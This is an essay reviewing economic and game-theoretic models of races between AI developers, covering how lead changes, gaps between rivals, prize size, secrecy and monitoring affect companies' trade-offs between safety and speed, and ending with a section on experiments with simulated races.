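Investors can have the same effect as loyal customers. If they give more money to whichever company is ahead, a brief lead can pay for the computing power behind the next model, and the company that fell behind becomes less likely to regain first place. Axios reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had reached its year-end target of $30 billion in annualised revenue eight months early, after its coding tool became popular. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether the company could pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow faster. A company in that position has more at stake in a launch than five weeks of extra profit. But many investors expect several companies to succeed, and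 one who had backed both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that a single dominant company would be the bigger concern. Such investors would be less likely to abandon a company for being second.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that in April 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated the cost of training a frontier model at about $100 million and expected the models then in development to cost about $1 billion. If leading brings in an extra $50 million a week, a lead of 37.5 weeks would bring in almost $1.9 billion, enough to cover the cost of training a $1 billion model. A five-week lead would bring in only about $250 million.

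The training cost has already been spent when the model is finished, so it shouldn't by itself affect the launch date. But a company that can't recover that cost may be unable to afford another model, so a missed launch could push it out of the market for good. Survival is worth much more than one turn in the lead, and this can encourage the company to rush the launch. High costs could also let a slight head start drive a rival out, as in the patent-race models. Before training begins, however, high costs can discourage racing, because a company that expects only short leads might decide not to train such an expensive model at all.

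The most serious objection is that the lead changes might stop. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes AI development as increasingly like a winner-take-all contest, in which the first company to reach key capabilities takes a disproportionate share of the rewards. AI that automates AI research could produce this result if it let its owner improve too quickly for anyone to catch up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models companies competing for such a final prize. Faster research improves a company's odds of winning the prize and also brings the prize closer, which makes it worth more today.

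Even a huge final prize doesn't necessarily make today's lead valuable. Suppose the two companies keep swapping places as before until a certain date, when whichever is leading wins everything. Today's leader has almost exactly a 50% chance of being in front a year from now if the median lead is seven weeks, and a 62.5% chance if it is 52 weeks. A final prize a year away would therefore add more pressure in the slow market. A final prize would add more pressure in the fast market only if it came within about 11 weeks of the end of testing.

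That conclusion depends on the companies continuing to swap places at random until the final date. If a better model already speeds up its developer's research, an early lead would make a later one more likely, and the pressure would start much sooner. But the developer can use a finished model for its own research while testers are still examining it. A race for the final prize would then put more pressure on training speed, and on any testing required before internal use, than on testing before a public launch.

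## Models in which developers trade safety for speed

Since 2013, researchers have built models of AI races in which the winner's product can cause a disaster. Going faster makes a disaster more likely, and a disaster harms every developer. Three of these models describe a single race for a very large final prize, in which each developer decides once how fast to go.

### How the gap between rivals sets the winner's safety

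*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity serves as the prize, because a team's payoff is lower by e when a rival succeeds in its place.

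Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to it, since that is the chance that its AI works. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore prefers to lose as long as:

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e

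The leader chooses the highest level of safety that gives the runner-up no reason to overtake. This level is s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.5, for a payoff of almost 0.5, compared with 0.3 for losing. The leader would then have to lower its own safety level, and the two would keep cutting safety until the leader reached 0.2. With a gap of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%.

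When enmity is 1, a developer that leads its closest rival by four weeks can spend about four weeks on safety and still come first. It can spend longer when enmity is lower, because the rival is less willing to take risks to win.

With more teams, the leader is more likely to have a close rival. If enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an average disaster risk of 42% with two teams and 67% with five.

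Safety also rises if winning matters less. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a pledge by developers to donate much of any enormous profit from AI. If every team pledged half of its winnings to causes that it valued as highly as its own profits, enmity would in effect fall by half. The leader with a gap of 0.1 would then choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

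### Why knowing a rival's position can raise the risk

The 42% figure assumes that both teams know both capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk is lower when the teams know less. If each team knows only its own capability, the average risk falls to 33%. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety and the risk is zero.

When capabilities are unknown, a team has to guess how far away its rival is. A small cut in safety changes the winner only if the two teams are almost level, so it probably adds danger for no gain. Once capabilities are public, two teams that turn out to be close know that a small cut could decide the race. A team that turns out to be far ahead has less reason to cut safety, but in this example it was already choosing full safety, so learning about its lead can't lower the risk any further. Three quarters of the time, the gap is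 less than 1 and the winner takes some risk.

When each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams cut the most corners but rarely win, so the risk is lower than when all capabilities are public. The risk can instead be higher when enmity between teams is low and cutting corners speeds up development a lot.

The harm from information about rivals depends heavily on the unrealistic assumption that the smallest advantage guarantees victory. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) make the side with the advantage more likely to win, but not certain to. Both sides then cut fewer corners on safety when they learn that the gap between them is wide, and more when they learn that it is narrow. As luck becomes more important, the benefit of discovering a wide gap grows relative to the harm of discovering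 a narrow one, and public information often becomes safer than private information. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two competing countries, also replaces the certain win with a chance of winning that rises gradually with the front-runner's advantage.

Emery and colleagues dropped a second assumption, that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In their model, the risk of disaster rises as the loser's precautions matter more, because the loser tends to be the weaker side, which takes fewer precautions, and because each side relies on the other's caution.

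Frequent launches let AI companies track one another's progress, and in October 2026 they could see that the top three were very close. In both models, learning that rivals are close raises risk.

### Why more firms put more into speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines the number of firms instead of the gap between them. In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. The industry's total resources stay the same however many firms share them.

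Splitting the industry into more firms moves more of that total into speed. A simplified calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose a firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's spending on speed:

p = x / X

Here x is the firm's own spending on speed and X is all firms' combined spending on speed. If X is 6 and two firms spend 3 each, a firm that moves one more unit from safety to speed raises its chance of winning from 3/6 to 4/7, or from 50% to 57%. If six firms spend 1 each, the same move raises a firm's chance from 1/6 to 2/7, or from 17% to 29%. The extra unit helps a small firm more because its rivals start with a larger share of the total chance of winning. But when every firm makes the same move, no firm's chance improves and the industry has less left for safety.

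Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that above a critical number of firms, the race becomes so dangerous that winning it has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm even if it had stayed out of the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

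Suppose that building AGI safely earns the winner $100 billion and a catastrophe costs every firm $100 billion. If there are few firms and the chance of catastrophe is 30%, the winner expects to gain $40 billion. If there are many firms and the chance is 60%, the winner expects to lose $20 billion, and every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose $60 billion, which is $40 billion more than it would expect to lose by winning.

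*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that making the catastrophe worse doesn't slow anyone down, because it appears in every player's payoff and so cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. Most models of this kind don't go that far. If deploying later makes a disaster less likely, as seems plausible when the extra time goes into testing, a developer has at least some reason to wait.

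Giving each firm more computing power or money always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes firms safer if there are fewer of them than the critical number, but more dangerous if there are more. A government that restricts computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms. UChicago Harris reports that Dziuda favours considering a combination of policies that would limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

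The fixed pool of resources is the part of this model that fits AI least well, because a new company usually brings new investment and existing companies don't have to give up their chips. The effect of adding firms also depends on how the disaster comes about. In *Competitively Irresponsible*, Polborn (2025) had earlier modelled players who compete through a dangerous activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, adding a second player creates the danger, but adding more makes every player less reckless.

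A lead change doesn't alter the number of firms, so this model applies to lead changes only indirectly. In the 1983 patent-race model by Fudenberg and colleagues, a follower stays in the race because it has some hope of overtaking the leader. If frequent lead changes give AI companies the same hope, more firms will stay in the race, and the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predicts that those firms would spend more on speed.

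### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

A developer has reasons to hurry even if it doesn't care about beating anyone. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan separates these reasons from the contest for first place. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to use for capability research. Each uses a fixed 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

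Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower company has more of it when it reaches each level of capability, but also spends longer at each dangerous level. With the parameter values Gan chose, the first effect is larger. The value of a month, V, is how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole period.

In one model, a catastrophe at any company wipes out the value of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, one company wins a commercial prize, and a company that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. A one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a company one year ahead of two rivals that are tied with each other wins 55% of the time.

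Each company stops slowing down when another month of delay would no longer be worthwhile for it, which happens when:

V = r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The three terms are the three reasons to hurry:

- Discounting, r, is 0.25% a month. It would apply equally to a single company or a group acting together.
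- The shared hazard, (N − 1)r, adds 0.5%. A company's research puts everyone at risk, but the company counts only its own third of the added hazard.
- The contest, κ(N − 1)π, adds 7.5%. Each month saved takes some of the chance of winning away from rivals.

A racing company accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the hazard by at least about 8.3%. If a common rule set the same research share for every company to maximise their joint profits, a month of delay would be worthwhile for a cut of 0.25%. The threshold is lower because one of the companies wins the prize however fast they move, so as a group they gain nothing by competing for it.

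The table shows what happens when one or both of the last two reasons no longer apply. The 37 months in the second row come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the research share.

| Case | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only: each company counts all the hazard from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
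| Shared hazard only: no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The research shares look implausibly small, but they are eventually enough to complete the research because computing power in the model doubles every six months. Over 69 months, it grows nearly 3,000-fold.

The contest's share of the danger depends on which of the two forces is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Removing the shared hazard first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only the remaining 39% of the reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as large a reduction in risk to make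 up for any advantage it loses by waiting.

The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. If a full-speed race carries a 25% risk, the contest explains 69% of the gap when removed first, 20% when removed second and 44% on average. Below a risk of about 12%, discounting and the shared hazard would make companies race at least as fast as the model assumes, even without the contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. The comparison is loose because those surveys don't assume a full-speed race, but a reader who accepts such figures has much less reason to blame the contest.

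Gan assumed the 18 months, taking them and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that companies would choose that speed. The calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain racing at that speed, if the other assumptions are right, but it can't show that real companies race because of the contest.

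The model is more useful for comparing changes. If the prize were a third as large and nothing else changed, companies would use 8% of their computing power for research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. Within the model, this is good support for the smaller-prize hypothesis. If every company instead raised the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to 54%, because companies would respond by racing faster. Gan expects the safety audits in the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement signed in September 2026, to have the same effect.

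A company achieves little by slowing down alone. If one company adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect that if one firm credibly commits to slowing down, its competitors will slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals' response to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize, and they speed up if it is small enough.

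### When nobody can get ahead

Gan also considers what would happen if every company published all its capability findings immediately. The companies would then share a single frontier, and each would have the same chance of winning however much research it did, so the contest would disappear.

Open publication would also remove the problem of the shared hazard. In the ordinary race, a company that does more research gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only a third of the added hazard. With open publication, its research speeds up all three companies, so its own arrival moves forward by only a third as much. It then gets a third of the benefit and bears a third of the hazard, the same balance the companies would face as a group. They slow to the common rule's pace, and the takeoff period lasts 69 months.

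Real publication would fall short of this ideal case. A company that published late would have a head start until then, and it would have a reason to speed up any research it kept private. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could also read the findings.

This result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues because companies in Gan's model can't get ahead by hurrying when they publish openly. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the winner's safety falls to zero as the gap between the top two teams closes, because two teams with equal capabilities can each win by being slightly less careful than the other. Under open publication, hurrying brings every company forward together, so they all choose the slowest and safest pace. The three companies in Gan's ordinary race are also level, but they put half of their computing power into research because any of them could gain a month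 on the others.

Frequent lead changes are good evidence that AI companies can still get ahead of one another. Their situation is therefore much closer to having a small gap between them than to open publication. If rivals copied each launch so quickly that its maker gained no advantage, the market would move towards Gan's ideal case, but the lead would then hardly change hands in any meaningful sense.

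How much a small gap matters depends on how strongly a lead determines who wins. In Armstrong's model, halving the gap halves the winner's safety. The gap matters much less in Gan's contest. With two companies and the same strength of contest, another month of head start adds about 1.9 percentage points to a company's chance of winning when the two are level, and about 1.5 when it is already a year ahead, so closing a year's gap makes hurrying only slightly more attractive. AI would be more like Gan's contest if customers switched easily to later models.

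In the fraction Δ/e, the compression hypothesis about lead changes corresponds to a smaller gap (Δ), and the smaller-prize hypothesis corresponds to lower enmity (e). If the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1 while enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.125, the winner's safety stays at 0.8. If the gap shrinks but enmity stays at 0.5, safety drops to 0.2.

Whether enmity falls depends on what the companies are racing for. All three models assume a final prize, and short leads needn't make that kind of prize smaller. A company that believed a final prize was close would therefore face a small gap between competitors without a smaller prize to offset it, which is the worst combination for safety.

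None of the three models includes repeated lead changes. In Armstrong's model, when capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and the runner-up affects the outcome only by being a threat. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms race to a single goal. In Gan's model, companies choose one research share for the entire period and can't change it after falling behind.

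AI may have no such endpoint. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe the alternative as a perpetual race to stay ahead. They expect companies in such a race to keep hurrying, especially when the gaps are small, but they expect a front-runner to have less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. This agrees with Armstrong's result about gaps but doesn't assume a final prize. They also acknowledge that coming first may bring little advantage, which would give companies less reason to hurry.

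More frequent releases would also increase the total risk. If each new leading model had a 2% chance of causing a serious accident, five releases in a year would carry an almost 10% chance of at least one such accident. Frequent enough releases could make the industry more dangerous even if each company's models became safer with every release.

Companies in a repeated race can also respond to what their rivals did last time. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a less knowledgeable country may catch up with or overtake the leader, and in each period both countries decide again whether to build the technology or wait. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can likewise adjust their pace during the race, so one firm's decision to slow down can depend on whether the other does.

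## Models in which developers watch each other and can slow down

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, examines when two firms that care only about profit and can watch each other would slow down without a government forcing them to.

### What a firm gives up by slowing down

Each firm in the model can raise its capability at any speed from zero to a maximum that is the same for both. The safety level, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g. Neither firm can change g, which is a fraction of their maximum speed. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the safety level. When the leader's capability is above the safety level, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, and the hazard rate depends on how far above it is. The follower's capability adds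 no danger.

At top speed, a firm's own progress makes its profit grow at a rate α, and its rival's progress makes it shrink at a smaller rate β. A leader that slows to the pace of safety, a fraction g of top speed, therefore loses (1 − g)α a year in profit growth. If its rival slows down too, the leader recovers (1 − g)β of this, so its net loss is only (1 − g)(α − β). In return, it avoids the hazard.

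Suppose, using invented figures, that α is 40% a year, β is 30% and safety rises at half the firms' top speed. Slowing down then costs 20% a year alone and 5% together. If the hazard rate is the same at every level above safety, the equilibria are:

| Hazard rate above the safety level | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| 5% to 20% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 20% a year | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

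With a hazard rate of 10% and a discount rate of 20%, two firms that start level at the safety threshold and pace forever are each worth 6.7 years of current profit. If they race, each is worth 5.0 years. Both firms prefer that they both pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too, because slowing down alone would leave it worth less.

Faster safety progress makes racing less attractive in this model. If safety rose at 80% of the top speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 8%, and a 10% hazard would rule out permanent racing. In Gan's model of three racing companies, more safety research made them race faster because it reduced the danger of racing. Safety progress reduces that danger here too, but it also raises the speed at which firms can advance with no danger, so they have less to gain by going faster.

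The model only partly supports the smaller-prize hypothesis. If a firm profited less from its own progress, so that α fell to 35%, the cutoffs would drop to 2.5% and 17.5%. But if a rival's progress did less damage, so that β fell to 25%, the lower cutoff would rise to 7.5%, because firms that hurt each other less also gain less by slowing down together.

### A leader that lets its rival catch up

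Under the pacing strategy, when one firm is ahead, the follower races and the leader waits for it to catch up. A leader at the safety threshold advances only as fast as safety does, while a leader slightly above it pauses, sometimes after racing briefly. When the firms are level, they wait for safety to catch up if necessary and then advance at its pace. If capability is too far above safety, they race instead, because waiting would mean forgoing too much profit and being exposed to danger for too long.

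Suppose the leader in the example is at the safety threshold and ahead by three months of top-speed development. If it slows to the pace of safety, the follower takes six months to catch up. The leader's prospects then depend on what the follower does.

| What happens | Value to the leader, in years of its current profit |
|---|---:|
| The leader keeps racing | 5.0 |
| The leader slows, and both firms pace once level | 6.2 |
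| The leader slows, but both firms race once level | 4.8 |

With these figures, the leader would give up its lead in exchange for a safe future only if that lead were less than about 14 months, because a longer wait would cost it too much profit.

A small gap between the firms therefore makes restraint easier in this model, whereas it made the winner less safe in Armstrong and colleagues' model. There, a leader that slows down too much loses a final prize. In this model, both firms keep earning after they draw level, and the former follower then has its own reason to slow down.

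### When progress is hidden

AI companies can test each other's released models but not unreleased ones. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. In the model, a capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only once deployed.

Pacing now depends on each firm's threat to race forever if it sees its rival go faster than the pace of safety. Until then, each firm keeps to that pace. A firm that cheats can race during the lag before its rival notices, and it keeps the lead it gains because the rival can only match its speed from then on.

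With the same invented figures and a hazard rate of 10%, pacing can last with lags of up to 28 months. At 6%, the limit is about five months. Even a very short lag makes pacing fail below the lower cutoff, while above the upper cutoff it can last with any lag. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. The paper suggests letting an outside evaluator such as METR track progress inside the companies.

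In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, secrecy made firms hurry less because they couldn't see when a rival was about to beat them. The two results are compatible if secrecy makes firms that are already racing hurry less but also makes it harder for them to agree to stop.

Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* shows how the time available to respond can shrink during a pause. It models two countries, with the follower six months behind the leader. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress by copying the leader. Copying becomes less useful as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. But because computing power keeps growing during the pause, a follower that secretly resumed development after two years could catch up in less than six months.

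With Gan's parameter values, the countries can sustain the agreement for about 19 months. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than they gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to about 32 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Closely matched rivals may therefore need heavy monitoring to confirm that each is waiting, even if they lose little by waiting.

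### When stopping is permanent

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. In the model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, and neither can restart. The danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends when both have stopped, and the firms keep earning from what they have built.

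If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go past the point where it would want to stop if it knew its rival would advance no further. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to continue.

Development also has a lower limit, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. In the model, a more capable rival never weakens a firm's incentive to improve, so the last firm still developing goes at least that far.

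One of the paper's examples shows how these limits depend on the prize. Each year of development a firm completes raises the value of the potential market by 30%. The hazard rate starts at 20% a year and grows continuously at 40% a year. The table varies how much of the market a firm wins by being one year ahead. Its chances of disaster come from adding up the hazard rate over time until the firms stop.

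| Market share when one year ahead | Lower limit, in years | Upper limit, in years | Chance of disaster by the upper limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 62% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 58% |
| 73% | 1.9 | 3.5 | 78% |

In the first row, being ahead wins no extra customers and the firms stop after a year. The more customers a lead attracts, the further they may go. This supports the smaller-prize hypothesis, although the prize here is the market share a firm gains by being ahead, not the length of time it stays ahead. A firm that continues after its rival has stopped keeps its lead permanently.

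When market share depends very strongly on capability, one firm may stop early and accept second place. Its rival then has fewer customers left to win and stops sooner than it otherwise would, which reduces the danger to both.

The upper limit depends on the assumptions that stopping is permanent and that it ends the danger. If firms could restart, threats to do so might lead them to race past the limit or to stop well before it. If the danger continued at the level the firms had reached, a high but steady danger wouldn't make them stop, because stopping wouldn't remove it. Firms already facing a high danger might even race for longer because they would have less future profit to protect.

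### Slow detection and distrust

A firm that stops first is vulnerable until its rival notices. In the meantime, its product no longer improves, the rival keeps taking its customers, and the danger continues.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 25%, and the discount rate is 10%. The hazard rate is 100% a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. If both firms stop now, each is worth 10 years of current profit. If both race forever, each is worth 1.2 years of current profit. A firm that stops while its rival races forever is worth 0.7 years.

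Stopping first is worthwhile if the rival is likely to notice soon enough and follow. The break-even rate of detection is:

ω = rα / (λ − α + β)

Here r is the discount rate and λ is the hazard rate. With these figures, ω is 1/15 a year, so racing forever is an equilibrium only if a stop takes more than 15 years to detect on average. The limit is this long because the danger is so extreme. At a hazard rate of 60%, it would be seven years.

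With faster detection, both firms eventually stop. Until then, they fight what Fudenberg and Koh describe as a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the other will stop first. When detection is fast enough, the time they spend beyond the upper limit is roughly proportional to the detection delay.

Distrust can cause more damage than delays in detection. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may never be willing to stop. If detection takes two years on average, the two firms can agree to stop together only if each thinks there is at least a 9% chance that the other is willing. Below that, they race until disaster strikes, even if both would have been willing to stop. A firm will stop first, without knowing what its rival will do, only if it thinks that chance is at least 17%.

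These thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in this example. If each firm thinks its rival is equally likely to be willing or unwilling, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most about 4%.

Faster detection doesn't always help when trust is low. It encourages a firm to stop first, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by racing until it sees its rival stop, and if both firms wait this way, neither stops. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at about 8%, they can still stop together when detection takes more than 28 months on average, but they always race when it takes between 7 and 28 months. A firm becomes willing to stop first only when detection takes less than 7 months.

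In the 1983 patent-race model by Fudenberg and his co-authors, by contrast, delay kept the follower in the race. Emery and colleagues cite a similar result from a later model by Bimpikis and co-authors, in which laggards try harder if they don't know how far ahead their rivals are.

In both the older patent-race models and the newer ones, a delay in seeing a rival's progress lets a firm gain ground before its rival can respond. In the newer models, this makes restraint harder. Faster observation usually reduces racing in both, but in the patent race this happens because one firm drops out, while in the newer models both firms can stay in business and slow down together.

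### Releasing early or letting a rival go first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models the decision to delay a launch, which is a much smaller step than stopping development. Two firms have finished products that may be unsafe. Each can release immediately, or test for one period and then decide whether to release. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one after the first period.

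An early release can win a lasting share of the market, which gives firms a reason to hurry. Suppose a safe product earns $100 million per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs it $100 million in liability. Each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and one period of testing would show whether it is. Releasing now loses $10 million on average in the first period, so firms that wanted to maximise their joint profit would wait.

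But if both products turn out to be safe, the firm that released first keeps more than half of the next period's market. Suppose the chance of this is 33%.

| Share kept by a firm that releases first | Expected gain from early release | Outcome |
|---:|---:|---|
| 60% | $3 million | Both test first |
| 75% | $8 million | Both test first, or both release now |
| 90% | $13 million | Both release now |

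The middle row has two equilibria because a firm expects to lose $10 million in the first period if it releases alone, but only $5 million if both firms release together and split the market. A gain of $8 million exceeds only the smaller loss, so a firm will release early if it expects its rival to, although both would be better off waiting. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out.

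Similar technology makes such a race more likely. If the two products were always both safe or both unsafe, the chance that both were safe would rise to 45%. Keeping 75% of the market would then be worth about $11 million, and both firms would release immediately, regardless of what each expected the other to do.

Similar technology can also make firms more patient, because each can learn from the other's release. Suppose two firms' products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60% chance of being unsafe. Testing catches only three quarters of unsafe products, and a firm that releases early gets 60% of a shared market. If one firm releases first, it expects to earn $4 million. Its rival watches the release, enters only if the product is safe, and expects to earn $16 million. If both test instead, each expects to earn about $7 million.

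Neither firm wants to release first, so both test, even though their joint profit would be higher if one of them released. Waiting can still benefit the public, since an early release exposes people to the danger. If the possible harm to society is large enough and the two periods matter about equally, the best outcome is for neither firm to release early.

Which effect is stronger depends partly on the quality of a firm's own tests. If the firm learns more from them than it would from its rival's experience, it gains little by waiting, and a rival's release makes it more eager to release too. If it learns less from them, it may prefer to let the rival take the risk.

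The model describes the decision to shorten the testing window better than any of the race models do. But it doesn't include safety investment in the wider sense, as the paper acknowledges. In the model, testing takes only time, and firms can't spend money to improve it or to make their products safer.

### A leader that expects to be overtaken

None of these models includes a leader that expects a rival to pass it whatever it does, so what they imply for such a leader has to be inferred. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a follower can catch up only if the leader slows down. If both firms race, the gap never changes, and if they pace, the follower catches up but does not pass the leader. Leapfrogging requires something the model leaves out, such as luck or uneven progress between launches. But companies that advance the frontier each time they overtake one another are not pacing in the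 model's sense, unless safety is still ahead of capability.

A leader that will soon be overtaken anyway should lose less by slowing down, because it has less of a lead to protect. But it also controls the frontier for less time, so it can prevent less of the danger. If the leader in the first example expects a rival to overtake it in seven weeks, slowing to the pace of safety until then would avoid a 1.3% chance of disaster but leave its profit about 2.7% lower afterwards. Slowing down would make sense for the firm only if it persuaded the rival to slow down too.

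Frequent lead changes could make it easier or harder for developers to convince each other that they would stop racing. A company whose rivals have always answered its launches with better models may doubt that they would ever stop, and in *Racing to Ruin* such doubt can be enough to keep everyone racing. But regular launches might make a real stop easier to notice. If a company that normally releases a model every two months releases nothing for six, its rivals have some evidence that it has slowed down, although it may only be keeping its progress secret.

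The launch decision again depends on whether customers stay. In Choi and colleagues' model, a company that expects to lose most of its new customers at the next lead change gains little by releasing early and should finish its tests. If a rival is about to launch a similar AI system, the company may also benefit from waiting, because it can see what goes wrong with the rival's system before releasing its own.

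## Experiments with people in simulated races

In the models so far, developers work out their best move. People often don't, so researchers have paid participants to race one another and recorded what they chose. Most of these experiments test patent-race models and measure how much players spend. One, from July 2026, is about safety and uses a game that the computer scientist The Anh Han and several colleagues designed to represent competition in AI.

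### The race game

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers racing to build a powerful AI over many rounds. In each round, both choose whether to follow safety precautions. The safe move costs c, while the unsafe move is free and makes a developer s times as fast. The developers split a market worth b each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize, B. A developer that never takes precautions has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that skips them half the time has a probability of p/2.

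In the paper's main example, b is 4, c is 1 and s is 1.5. If both developers are safe, each gets half the market and pays for precautions, earning 4/2 − 1 = 1. If only one is unsafe, it takes 1.5/2.5 of the market, worth 2.4, and the safe one earns 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. If both are unsafe, each earns 2. Before counting any setback, the unsafe move earns 1.4 more whatever the rival does, and it is also faster.

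Suppose the prize is so large that income from the rounds hardly matters. Two unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so both are better off unsafe unless p is above 1 − 1/s, or 33%. Han and colleagues assume that developers copy whoever earns more. Against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents, an unsafe developer wins three times as much as a safe one, because it wins the whole prize against safe opponents and half against unsafe ones, while a safe developer wins half against safe opponents and nothing against unsafe ones. The unsafe developer also wins 1.5 times as fast, so others copy it unless p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. When p is between 33% and 78%, copying therefore makes all developers unsafe, even though they would all be better off safe.

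A more distant prize makes this trap smaller. If the race takes a million rounds instead of 100, a prize of 10,000 adds only 0.01 to a developer's income per round. If nobody can be caught skipping precautions, and every developer is either always safe or always unsafe, the range shrinks to between 50% and 64%. This fits the smaller-prize hypothesis, although here the final prize matters less, rather than a temporary lead. Developers that start safe and then copy their rival's last move do even better in a long race, and can displace unsafe ones whenever p is above 25%. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races, but they count only the developers' earnings, not harm to the public.

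The results also depend on who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) reports much less unsafe behaviour in simulations where a few developers had far more rivals than the rest did.

### What people did in the game

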